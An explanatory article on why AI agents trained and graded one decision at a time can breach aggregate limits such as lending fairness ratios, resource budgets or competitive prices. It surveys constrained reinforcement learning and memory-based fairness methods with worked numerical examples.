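# Training agents to respect constraints that only appear in aggregate across many actions

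## What an aggregate constraint is and why single decisions hide it

An aggregate constraint is a limit on a total, rate, ratio or distribution over many actions, which no single action can meet or break. Examples include a monthly cap on water drawn from a reservoir and a rule that a hiring process must not shut out one sex. Such limits matter more as companies hand repeated decisions to software agents, because developers usually train and check agents one case at a time.

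Suppose a lender lets an AI agent decide its loan applications. Over a year, 500 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply. The agent approves 300 from group A (60%) and 210 from group B (42%), so group B's approval rate is 0.70 times group A's. Each of the 290 refusals in group B has a defensible reason on file, such as a short credit history or debts too large for the applicant's income. A reviewer who read any one of those files would find nothing wrong with it. Yet under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

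To reach a ratio of 0.8, the agent would have had to approve 240 people from group B, 30 more than it did. The ratio doesn't show which 30 those should have been, and reversing any one refusal in group B raises it by only about 0.003. Withdrawing 38 approvals from group A would also raise the ratio above 0.8 without helping anyone.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

The rule comes from employment law, not lending. It appears in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, adopted jointly with three other federal bodies. Under the guidelines, agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Adverse impact, more commonly called disparate impact, is a markedly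 worse outcome for one group under a rule that looks neutral, whether or not anyone intended it.

The 0.8 line has exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. If an employer picks six of ten applicants from one group and four of ten from the other, the ratio is 0.67, which is worse than the lender's. But a gap at least that big would occur about half the time if every applicant had a 50% chance of being picked. The lender's gap of 18 percentage points, with 500 in each group, is more than five standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Where the numbers are too small, the guidelines let agencies consider results from a longer period, or from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere.

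A low ratio is not conclusive either, because an employer can defend a selection procedure by validating it, which means showing with evidence that it relates to job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) applied this framework to automated hiring tools. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Burrows still treats job relevance as the question to ask of any AI screen.

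The law on these tests is changing. Lending had its own version, an "effects test" in the federal credit rule, which the National Consumer Law Center dates to 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it in a rule effective 21 July 2026, though the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), thought it unclear whether courts would accept the bureau's reading. The EEOC also plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the employment guidelines; the National Law Review reported a federal agenda that projected final action in November 2026 and effect in January 2027. A lender may want to keep its ratio above 0.8 whatever the law ends up requiring, and the technical problem of getting an agent to do so stays the same.

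### Prices and scarce resources

Market distortion works the same way. Suppose several shops each let an agent set the price of a product that would sell for $10 under independent competition, and the agents settle at $12. Each agent's choice makes sense on its own, because a price cut would reduce its margin and rivals would match it within the hour. Economists call such a price supracompetitive, and a natural measure of the distortion is how far the price exceeds the competitive level, here 20%. The measure's weak point is the competitive price, which nobody observes in a real market. Analysts have to estimate it from costs and demand, whereas researchers who run collusion experiments set both and can calculate it.

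*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of resource concentration in which agents working for well-resourced users monopolise scarce goods such as appointment slots. Suppose ten agents book 1,000 slots. If each agent gets 100 slots, or 10%, the sum of the squared percentage shares is 1,000. If one agent gets 550 and the other nine get 50 each, the sum is 3,250. In both cases, every booking takes a free slot for a customer who wants it.

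Competition authorities use this sum to measure how concentrated a market is. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, for which the sum is 2,600. A single firm with the whole market gives the maximum of 10,000. In its merger guidance, the department treats markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. That threshold is for firms in a market, and a booking platform would have to choose its own.

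### Agents, policies and instances

An agent is a program that observes a situation, takes an action, and then faces whatever situation results. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to choose an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Anything left out of the reward has no direct effect on this adjustment. For the lender, the situation is an application, the action is to approve or refuse, and the reward could be the profit or loss on the loan.

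A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It becomes a language-model agent when developers connect it to tools, so that it can search a database, send a message or approve a loan by producing text, and receive the results as more text. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train these agents. The model attempts a task, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader usually sees one attempt at a time.

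An instance is one running copy of a model. Each instance has its own context, the text it is currently processing, and usually can't see what other copies are doing. Copying a model costs little, and Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. So the "agent" in the lending example could be 1,000 instances that each decide one application and never see another.

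### Five forms of limit

Aggregate constraints limit different things, and what a constraint limits affects how easy it is to work out how one more action changes the total.

| Form | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Budget on a sum | The total of some quantity over all actions | Withdrawals from a reservoir stay under a million litres a month |
| Rate | The share of actions with some property | At most 5% of refusals are mistakes |
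| Ratio between groups | One group's rate divided by another's | Group B's approval rate is at least 0.8 of group A's |
| Distance between distributions | The gap between an actual spread and a reference spread | The people who see an advert resemble the people eligible to see it |
| Market outcome | A result that depends on how others respond | Prices stay within 5% of the competitive level |

A limit on a sum is the easy case, because the amount of water each withdrawal takes from a reservoir doesn't depend on the others. The withdrawal that takes the total over the limit can be the same size as all the others, and can seem to be at fault only because it came last. If one withdrawal is large enough to break the budget by itself, an ordinary per-action limit is enough. A limit on a rate works much like a limit on a sum once the number of actions is known. For example, a 5% limit on mistakes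 across 400 refusals allows 20 mistakes.

Ratios are harder to handle. With equal numbers of applicants, the four-fifths condition requires group B's approvals minus 0.8 times group A's to be at least zero. For the lender, that is 210 minus 240, a shortfall of 30. But in March the lender doesn't know how many people from each group will apply by December, so it can't tell how much one approval will matter.

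A distance measures how much two whole distributions differ. If women make up half the people eligible to see an advert but 35% of those who see it, one standard measure, half the sum of the absolute differences, gives 0.15. Meta trains its system for housing adverts towards a target of this kind. A market outcome is harder still, because even a complete log of one seller's prices does not determine it. A price of $12 does little damage if rivals sell at $10, but a lot if they all raise their prices to match.

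### Who could see a breach

The form of a limit does not determine who can detect a violation. If one lending agent handles all 1,000 applications and keeps a tally, it could notice by spring that the ratio is slipping and change course. If 1,000 instances of one model handle an application each, none of them can notice, so whoever pools their logs has to check. That person also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Under the employment guidelines, employers should keep records by race and sex. If they do not, agencies may infer adverse impact where a group is underrepresented in the job.

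Some breaches, most obviously the inflated price, are visible only to someone who observes several companies' agents. The same can be true when an approval ratio is breached. Suppose the 1,000 applications from the opening example went to two lenders.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 | 260 of 400 (65%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.92 |
| Lender 2 | 40 of 100 (40%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 0.94 |
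| Both together | 300 of 500 (60%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 0.70 |

Each lender clears 0.8 comfortably, but the combined figures are the same ones that failed, because most of group B applied to the stricter lender. Whether anyone has breached the constraint is debatable, because neither lender treats the groups very differently, yet someone from group B is much less likely to get a loan. Anyone who writes an aggregate constraint must therefore specify which set of actions it covers, since the same decisions can pass at one level and fail at another.

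An aggregate can also be acceptable when one of its parts looks bad. Under the "bottom line" provision of the employment guidelines, agencies look first at the total selection process for a job. If that shows no adverse impact, they usually leave its components alone, even if one test has uneven pass rates across groups. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, argue more generally that whether components behave well or badly does not determine whether their effect on the system is good or bad, and that the effect can be assessed only at the system level, against the system's goal.

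### Why approving actions one at a time gives no signal about the total

In the single-lender example, each group might contain 210 applicants who are clearly creditworthy, 200 who clearly are not, and 90 borderline applicants whom a careful loan officer could reasonably approve or refuse. The agent approves the borderline applicants in group A, who tend to have long credit histories, and refuses those in group B, who tend to have short ones. This results in the 300 approvals in group A and the 210 in group B.

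A grader who sees one file at a time gives all 1,000 decisions full marks. It would do the same for an agent that refused every borderline applicant (210 approvals in each group), one that approved them all (300 in each), and one that favoured group B (210 in group A and 300 in group B). Group B's approval rate divided by group A's ranges from 0.70 to 1.43 across these policies, yet they all receive the same reward. Reinforcement learning moves a policy towards higher reward, so it can't steer the agent towards any one of them. The agent's final policy depends instead on incidental factors, such as the habits of past loan officers in its training data. More training does not help, because every additional file graded this way also gets full marks.

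In symbols, the total reward is r(x₁, a₁) + … + r(xₙ, aₙ), where each term depends on one application x and one decision a. No term contains the ratio, because the ratio depends on all n decisions jointly. The problem can get worse if the reward does differ slightly between approving and refusing, say because short credit histories bring slightly lower expected profit. Training then pushes all 90 of group B's borderline cases toward the same decision, regardless of the effect on the ratio.

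A more careful reviewer might check whether the agent would have made the same decision on each file if the applicant had belonged to the other group. This catches an agent that uses group membership directly but misses one that relies on length of credit history, because changing the group on the form doesn't change the credit history, and the reason for refusal is real.

Each file shows a group and an outcome, and anyone can compute the ratio from 1,000 such pairs. A reviewer who passes each file without keeping a tally loses that information. Keeping a tally is enough to detect a violation, but it solves only part of the training problem. A penalty at the end of the year is one number for 1,000 decisions, and the training algorithm still has to determine which of them to change.

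Pre-release testing often has the same gap. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, and that errors acceptable in isolation could compound in a network of agents. Lee and colleagues argue that aligning each agent individually does not guarantee an aligned population, and suggest auditing agents as a group. They draw on experiments in which individually unbiased agents developed strong collective biases by interacting. The lender's instances cause harm without interacting at all, simply because their decisions add up.

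Evidence on whether agents can learn to respect such limits comes from mathematical results about idealised decision problems, simulations of lenders and employers, experiments with language-model agents, and a few deployed systems. Researchers who work on monitoring instead study whether someone outside the agents can catch a breach from the record of their actions or from the reasoning they write down.

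## What constrained reinforcement learning can guarantee

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces a single end-of-year penalty with a penalty on every action, proportional to what the action adds to the total, and adjusts the penalty rate until the total stays within the limit. Researchers have proved that this works for some kinds of limits, though often they have shown only that the total stays within the limit on average.

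### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r for each action in each state, and fixed probabilities for which state comes next. It also has one or more costs c, each with a limit d. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the problem as finding the policy that does the following:

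- maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]
- subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d, for each cost.

E is the average over everything random, including which situations arise and which actions a randomized policy picks. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less.

Discounting suits aggregate constraints poorly because it gives later costs less weight. With γ = 0.99, a withdrawal from a reservoir 500 decisions from now counts less than 1% as much as the same withdrawal today, so an agent could meet a discounted limit just by delaying its withdrawals. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) note in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the same limit on the long-run average. An undiscounted total over a fixed period, or an average per decision, is usually closer to what the people who set a limit intend.

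### Turning the limit into a price

Write R(π) for the expected reward of a policy π and C(π) for its expected cost. The Lagrangian combines them:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The number λ ≥ 0 is the shadow price. The formula subtracts λ for each unit of cost above the limit and adds λ for each unit below it. Because λd is the same for every policy, maximising L for a fixed λ means maximising the total of r − λc. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which every action has its own score.

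In the Lagrangian L, the multiplier term never lowers the value of a policy that respects the limit, so for any multiplier the maximum of L is at least the best reward achievable within the limit. The lowest of these maxima may still exceed that reward, and the duality gap is the difference between them. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with some margin.

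The proof describes a policy by the discounted share of time the agent spends on each combination of state and action. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and any blend of two achievable sets of shares is also achievable. The problem is therefore a linear program, though it looks much harder when written in terms of policies. The result nearly carries over to neural networks, which can only approximate an arbitrary policy. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the error in the shares can be up to 100 times the network's worst error in any one state.

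The usual way to find the price is a primal-dual algorithm:

1. Start with a price, usually zero.
2. Train the policy on reward minus price times cost.
3. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
4. Raise the price if the average cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below, in proportion to the difference, but never below zero.
5. Go back to step 2.

If no policy can meet the limit, the price rises forever.

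### A worked example

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B gives a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0, and the average cost may not exceed 0.3. If the agent takes A with probability p, its average reward is 0.4 + 0.6p and its average cost is p. The best policy within the limit takes A 30% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.58.

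With a penalty of λ, A is worth 1 − λ and B is worth 0.4. The agent always takes A when λ is below 0.6 and never takes it when λ is above 0.6. The maximum of L is 1 − 0.7λ for λ up to 0.6 and 0.4 + 0.3λ for higher values. This maximum is lowest at λ = 0.6, where it equals 0.58, so there is no duality gap and 0.6 is the right penalty.

But the correct penalty doesn't determine which policy is right. With a penalty of 0.6, both actions score 0.4, so always choosing A, always choosing B and any mix of the two get the same score. The lender's grader had the same problem, since it gave full marks to every way of treating the borderline applicants.

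In this example, the algorithm makes one decision per round. The Lagrange multiplier starts at zero and changes each round by 0.1 times the difference (cost minus limit), and the agent takes B when indifferent. The agent takes A for the first nine rounds, and the multiplier rises by 0.07 each time. When the multiplier reaches 0.63, the agent switches to B, which lowers it by 0.03 a round. After that, the multiplier moves between 0.57 and 0.66, and the agent takes A in three of every ten rounds.

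| Rounds so far | Times the agent took A | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 36 | 0.360 | 0.616 |
| 1,000 | 306 | 0.306 | 0.584 |
| 10,000 | 3,006 | 0.3006 | 0.5804 |

The early excess stays in the total, but its effect on the average shrinks as the agent makes more decisions. In this run the Lagrange multiplier always equals 0.1 times the total excess so far. Since the multiplier never goes above 0.66, the total excess never goes above 6.6, however long the agent runs.

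In every round, the agent follows either "always A" or "always B", and only alternating between them gives the right average. A fixed penalty produces no alternation, so it can't produce the mixture on its own. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with three regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in the third, between them. With any fixed weights on the regions, either the agent stays in one of the first two, or it spends half its time in the third, or all policies are equally good.

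Even where some fixed penalty would work, it can be hard to find. Achiam and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot violated the constraint heavily, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

### Ways to get the right mixture

One option is to save every policy that training produces and pick among them at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that guarantees for primal-dual methods typically cover only such a mixture. In the example, the expected cost is 0.3 however often the operator picks, but the agent's behavior differs greatly. If the operator picks again for each decision, the agent takes A 30% of the time. If the operator picks once before deployment, there is a 30% chance that the agent always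 takes A and a 70% chance that it never does.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, object to this kind of averaging during training as well. Excessive caution in one round can cancel out a breach in another, so a method can break the limit every few rounds and still have a recorded total violation of zero. Over ten rounds of the cycle above, the differences between cost and limit sum to zero, but the breaches alone sum to 2.1. Their example is a vehicle that crashes into a wall, because careful driving in the next episode can't undo the crash.

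This objection is weaker for many aggregate constraints. An annual water budget, for example, is meant to let a light month offset a heavy one. Cancellation is a problem when it crosses a boundary the limit was meant to have, such as when a lender makes up for a bad ratio this year with next year's applicants.

A better option is to train a single policy that randomises. Müller and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both add a small bonus for randomness, called entropy regularisation. The best policy then changes smoothly with the penalty weight on the constraint instead of jumping, so a fixed penalty weight can produce the mixture. In the two-action example, with a bonus weight of 0.1, the policy chooses A half the time at a penalty weight of 0.6 and 30% of the time at about 0.685.

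Guarantees for this approach have improved quickly. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of policy updates by about 1,000 under Müller and colleagues' bound and by about 11 under Lu and colleagues' bound, though the two apply to slightly different settings. Both are upper bounds. They cover problems with few enough states to list in a table or, in Lu and colleagues' case, policies with a simple mathematical form, so neither applies to a language model that reads loan files.

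Constrained policy optimization (CPO), developed by Achiam and colleagues, updates the policy in small steps. Each step raises the reward as far as it can without pushing the estimated cost over the limit, and recalculates from scratch the multiplier that weighs cost against reward. In the two-action example, CPO would raise p gradually to 0.3 and stop there. In the robot experiments, it kept costs close to the limit for most of training, while a primal-dual method often overshot or undershot. CPO's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results, because the amount by which cost may exceed the limit includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Later work such as *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to meet the expected-cost limit at every step of training with a chosen level of confidence.

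Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train the agent on many values of the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty weight on the constraint, and include the current value in the agent's state so that it learns what to do at each one. During deployment, a simple rule keeps updating the multiplier from the measured totals. The agent then alternates like the agent in the table, and the multiplier records how far it has strayed from the limit.

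Constrained reinforcement learning can guarantee that the long-run average respects the limit with probability one, not just in expectation. The reward falls short of the best possible by at most half the step size times the square of the largest one-step difference between cost and limit. This bound is about 0.025 in the two-action example. The proof assumes finite bounds, unbiased measurements of the totals, and the existence of a policy that meets the limits with room to spare.

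In a simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. An ordinary primal-dual learner also alternates, but it has to relearn its behaviour whenever the Lagrange multiplier crosses the threshold. In the three-region example, this took about 8,000 training runs, while the shortfall grew. Updating the multiplier is simple for a single agent, but 1,000 instances that can't see one another need someone to combine their constraint measurements and send them a multiplier.

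### Limits on average and limits in every run

A CMDP limits the average over all possible runs, but a regulator sees only one run. If the limit on action A is 30% of decisions, an agent that takes A with probability 0.3 each time meets it exactly in expectation. In a run of 100 decisions, that agent still takes A more than 30 times about 45% of the time. The typical deviation shrinks in longer runs, from 4.6 percentage points at 100 decisions to under half a point at 10,000, but the chance of exceeding the limit at least slightly stays near one half.

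A chance constraint addresses this by requiring a run's total cost to stay within the budget with a stated probability. To take A at most 30 times in 100 decisions with 95% probability, the agent has to lower p to about 0.23, which reduces its average reward from 0.58 to about 0.54.

An ordinary CMDP can enforce a chance constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps in a run to, say, 0.05. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't be higher than the expected number, so it is also at most 5%. This is stricter than necessary, and for budgets it is far too strict. To guarantee at most a 5% chance of more than 30 As, a designer who relies only on the expected total has to keep it to about 1.5.

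Handling chance constraints directly is harder because whether a run passes depends on its whole history, not on a sum of separate expected contributions. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, track the remaining budget and calculate the probability of a breach from it. They prove upper and lower bounds on the data needed that match except for logarithmic factors. Their result assumes a solver for the planning problem, which may be very slow.

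Chance constraints can also create a bad incentive, because an optimiser with a 5% allowance for breaches will use it where it gains the most. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that break the constraint in some runs to reduce operating costs. In one test environment, the average operating cost was 0.96 for runs that broke the constraint and 16.38 for runs that respected it. Optimising only the performance of the safe runs narrowed the gap, to 6.85 against 16.23. A chance constraint also doesn't limit the size of a breach, so it gives an agent that has already exceeded its annual budget no incentive to stop.

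An almost-sure constraint requires the total to stay within the budget with probability one. In the two-action example, an agent with no memory can meet this limit only by always choosing B, which earns 0.4 per decision. An agent that counts can take A 30 times and then switch to B, averaging 0.58 over 100 decisions without ever exceeding the budget. Making the limit hard therefore doesn't reduce the reward in this example if the agent can count.

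*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) proved the general version. A policy needs to take into account the remaining budget as well as the current state, and these two are enough. An action is permissible only if the remaining budget covers the worst that could follow, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The agent must therefore reserve enough budget for any possible bad outcome, however unlikely.

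Yu and colleagues also put the running excess in the state, but they aim for a less strict guarantee. With high probability, the excess that actually occurs stays within a bound that grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions. From 10,000 to 1,000,000 decisions, the permitted total excess grows about tenfold, while the permitted excess per decision falls to about a tenth.

### Which aggregate constraints fit

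The theory needs each action to make its own contribution to a sum, in an environment whose probabilities stay fixed.

| Form of limit | Does it fit a CMDP? |
|---|---|
| Budget on a sum | Yes, directly |
| Rate | Yes, after rearranging it as a sum |
| Ratio between groups | Yes, if decisions don't affect who applies |
| Distance between distributions | Yes, as several limits at once, if the reference is fixed |
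| Market outcome | Only if the other agents' behaviour is fixed |

A rule that at most 5% of refusals may be mistakes can be written as a limit on a sum, with the number of mistakes minus 0.05 times the number of refusals required to be at most zero. The four-fifths rule can be written similarly when the two groups have equal numbers of applicants. A designer can assign a cost of 0.8 to each approval in group A and −1 to each approval in group B, and require the expected total to be at most zero.

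When the multiplier on this cost is positive, approving someone from group B earns a bonus and approving someone from group A incurs a penalty, so the agent starts approving more of group B's borderline applicants. If the agent can see group membership, it may treat two otherwise identical applicants differently, which discrimination law may forbid. The designer could hide the group from the agent and use it only to calculate the bonuses and penalties during training. The agent could then shift the ratio only through other features that differ between the groups.

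The rearrangement fails when decisions change who applies, for example if refusals discourage later applicants from group B. The number of applicants in each group then also depends on the policy, so multiplying out the ratio gives products of expectations, which can't be expressed in a linear program. Having more groups is less of a problem, because comparing each group with the highest-rate group takes one limit per ordered pair, or 20 for five groups.

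*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) contrasts work on CMDPs, which mostly restricts a cost that depends on the state, with fairness constraints, which equalise statistics across groups. This difference is partly a matter of convention, since the paper's own constraint caps the difference between two groups' average scores after a round of lending, and for a single round that is a pair of linear limits.

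A limit on how far an advert's audience may differ from a target mix can be written as a set of linear limits. Keeping women between 45% and 55% of the audience takes two, and more categories need more. The main risk is that a system can meet these limits on average while the actual audience is unbalanced. For example, a system could choose once, with equal probability, between showing the advert only to women and showing it only to men. The expected audience would be perfectly balanced, but the actual audience would be all women or all men.

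The theorems above fit market outcomes worst. A seller can treat rivals that follow fixed pricing rules as part of the environment, but if the rivals are also learning, the probabilities change as they learn and the theorems no longer apply.

### Very many groups at once

A lender that meets its limits for each sex and each ethnic group separately can still violate them for women of one ethnic group. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d combinations, about a million for 20 attributes, so an algorithm that keeps a separate penalty weight for each combination soon becomes impractical as d grows.

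*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing the groups by treating the problem as a repeated game. A regulator looks for the group doing worst and puts weight on its reward. A learner then solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the new weights, and the two repeat this many times. The result is the mixture of all the learner's policies.

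The regulator needs a search procedure that can find the worst-off group without checking every group. With such a procedure, the part of the bound on the number of rounds that depends on the groups grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from 10 attributes to 20 raises the number of groups from about 1,000 to about a million but only doubles that part. For problems with too many states to list, the proof also requires a small set of test cases such that any two groups differ on at least one of them. Groups defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes have such a set, with one test case per attribute.

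The experiment is much more modest than the theory. An agent moved around a network whose nodes were divided into three groups by their number of connections, and every group had to receive an average reward of at least 0.04 per step. The mixture met all three minimums after a few rounds, whereas the best policy without them was to go to a node in the group with the highest reward and stay there. Three groups that don't overlap do not test the method's main advantage, and the experiment used a simpler algorithm that has no proof of fast convergence.

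The guarantee also holds only on average over the mixture, so any one policy in it could treat some group badly. Eaton and colleagues propose to fix this by counting shortfalls without crediting surpluses. But their appendix applies this to the average of the whole mixture, so the same mixtures remain acceptable. If half the policies give a group nothing and the other half give it twice the minimum, the group's average still meets the minimum and no shortfall is counted. Ruling this out would require counting each policy's shortfall before averaging.

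### What the proofs assume

All of these results assume that the cost is the right one and that someone measures it. Yu and colleagues take the reward and cost functions as known and have the algorithm learn only how the environment responds. A lender rarely knows these functions. To limit mistaken refusals, for example, it has to know whether the people it turned away would have repaid, which it normally never finds out.

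The algorithm constrains only the recorded cost, so measurement errors affect the agent's behavior. Suppose the log in the two-action example misses half of the As at random. The algorithm will adjust the penalty until the recorded cost averages 0.3, but the agent will then be taking A 60% of the time. A running penalty doesn't help, because it relies on the same log.

The proofs also assume that deployment resembles training. Suppose the agent with the randomised policy adapts to current rewards while its penalty stays fixed at 0.685. If the reward for A rises from 1 to 1.05, the agent will take A about 41% of the time instead of 30%. Updating the penalty during deployment would correct this, given accurate measurements and enough time, but the agent would exceed the limit until the penalty had risen enough.

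A designer might instead require the limit to hold in every environment within some range, but the penalty method can then fail. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which uncertainty about the environment creates a duality gap, so even the best penalty weight doesn't recover the highest reward achievable within the limit. In that example, the gap closes only when the uncertainty disappears.

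## What an agent must remember and what many copies must share

Fairness between groups usually requires memory, just as the hard budget did in the two-action example. Suppose the lender receives a borderline application from group B in October. If group B's approvals are far behind, approving the application moves the ratio closer to 0.8. If the ratio is already 0.95, the lender can decide on other grounds. The application is identical in both cases, so a policy whose only input is the application can't respond differently to them.

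### When to check the totals

A decision problem is Markovian when the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, argue that fairness over a series of decisions often breaks this condition, because it depends on who has received what so far and on when someone checks. In their example, an organisation delivers 80,000 vaccine doses to countries A and B in four monthly shipments of 20,000. It could send the first two shipments to A and the last two to B, or split every shipment equally. Either way, each country ends up with 40,000 doses. The table applies the paper's four kinds of fairness to the plan that serves A first.

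| Kind of fairness | When someone compares the totals | Gap between A and B, in doses |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | At the end | 0 |
| Periodic | At fixed intervals, here every two months | 40,000, then 0 |
| Anytime | After every step, here every month | 20,000, 40,000, 20,000, 0 |
| Bounded | When some condition holds, here once 60,000 doses have gone out | 20,000 |

If the shipments were equal, every gap would be zero. A lender whose ratio counts only at the end of each year is subject to periodic fairness. It could refuse most group B applicants until the autumn and still pass.

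The designer must also decide how to combine several checks. In the plan that serves A first, the average monthly gap is 20,000 doses and the worst is 40,000. Neither figure shows which country was behind, so a later batch that served B first would look just as unfair, although the two batches together favour neither country. The gaps cancel only if the designer adds up each country's surplus or shortfall separately.

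### Adding a tally to the state

The remedy is to add a memory to the state, with a fixed rule for updating it after each action. The agent then chooses its actions based on both the situation and the memory. Standard reinforcement learning works again, provided the fairness score adds up over time like a reward.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the quantities that fairness depends on take only finitely many values and a machine with finitely many internal states can compute them from the history. Finite memory is therefore enough for a count over a fixed year, but not for one that can grow forever.

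With 500 applicants in each group, the lender's two approval counts can form 251,001 different pairs. For the four-fifths rule, the agent could remember one number instead of both counts, five times group B's approvals minus four times group A's. That number takes at most 4,501 values, and the lender passes if the number is zero or more at the end of the year.

Even a few thousand memory values slow learning down, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to try its actions at each of them. FairQCM, the algorithm in *Remembering to Be Fair*, reduces this slowdown. It builds on Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward for each action in each state. After every real step, FairQCM calculates what the new memory and the reward would have been if the tally had been different, and learns from these imagined steps too. If a customer who has had three doughnuts receives a fourth,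 the agent can also use that event to learn about giving a sixth to someone who has had five. This works because the tally doesn't affect who comes to the counter.

For problems small enough to list in a table, the estimates converge to the correct values under the usual conditions for Q-learning. The algorithm must choose the imagined tallies before it sees the outcome of the action. For example, if it added imagined steps only after winning a lottery, it would overestimate the chance of winning.

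One experiment simulated a doughnut shop that bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and the agent picks who gets the doughnut. Its score at each step is the sum of log(1 + tally) over all the customers, where a customer's tally is the number of doughnuts they have received, so giving a doughnut to the person with the fewest raises the score most. If the agent picks someone who isn't there, it scores zero for that step. FairQCM reached higher fairness scores than both agents that kept the same tally without imagined steps and a recurrent neural network that had to learn how to remember. The recurrent network stopped wasting doughnuts sooner.

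In a second experiment, a bank lent to four people, two from each of two groups, over 40 steps. Repayment probabilities started at 0.5 in one group and 0.9 in the other. Each repaid loan raised a borrower's probability by 0.1, and each default lowered it by 0.1. The bank gained 1 from a repaid loan and lost 1 on a default, so loans to the weaker group only broke even on average at first. The bank had to make a 10% profit margin while keeping the number of loans to each group as equal as possible. Every method reached the margin, and FairQCM had the best fairness score.

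These are tiny problems, and part of FairQCM's lead in the doughnut shop may come from extra computation. It learned from batches of 2,048 steps, while the other agents with a tally used batches of 64.

### Letting old decisions fade

A full tally keeps growing for as long as the agent runs. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose giving less weight to older amounts. At each step, the agent multiplies each person's tally by γ, a number below 1, and then adds what that person has just received. Here γ discounts the past, unlike the discount factor in a CMDP, which applies to the future.

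If nobody can receive more than 1 per step, the memory never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this limit is 100, whereas a full tally can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps. The weight on a past decision halves every 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and every 6.6 steps at γ = 0.9.

In Kumar and Yeoh's experiment, an agent hands out two resources per step among ten people, two of whom consistently benefit more from them. Maximizing total benefit alone would mean always serving those two. Kumar and Yeoh trained each agent for a million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and measured inequality from the true totals regardless of what the agent remembered. With a full tally, the agent did well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. Agents with a fading memory learned at every length. The best value of γ depended on the goal, but 0.99 was a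 robust choice for both goals tested.

The full tally seems to fail because the agent learns too slowly with it. In some runs the agent was still improving when training stopped. The size of the memory also depends on what goes into it. For example, the lender's single number stays near zero if the agent keeps the ratio near 0.8, although nothing forces it to.

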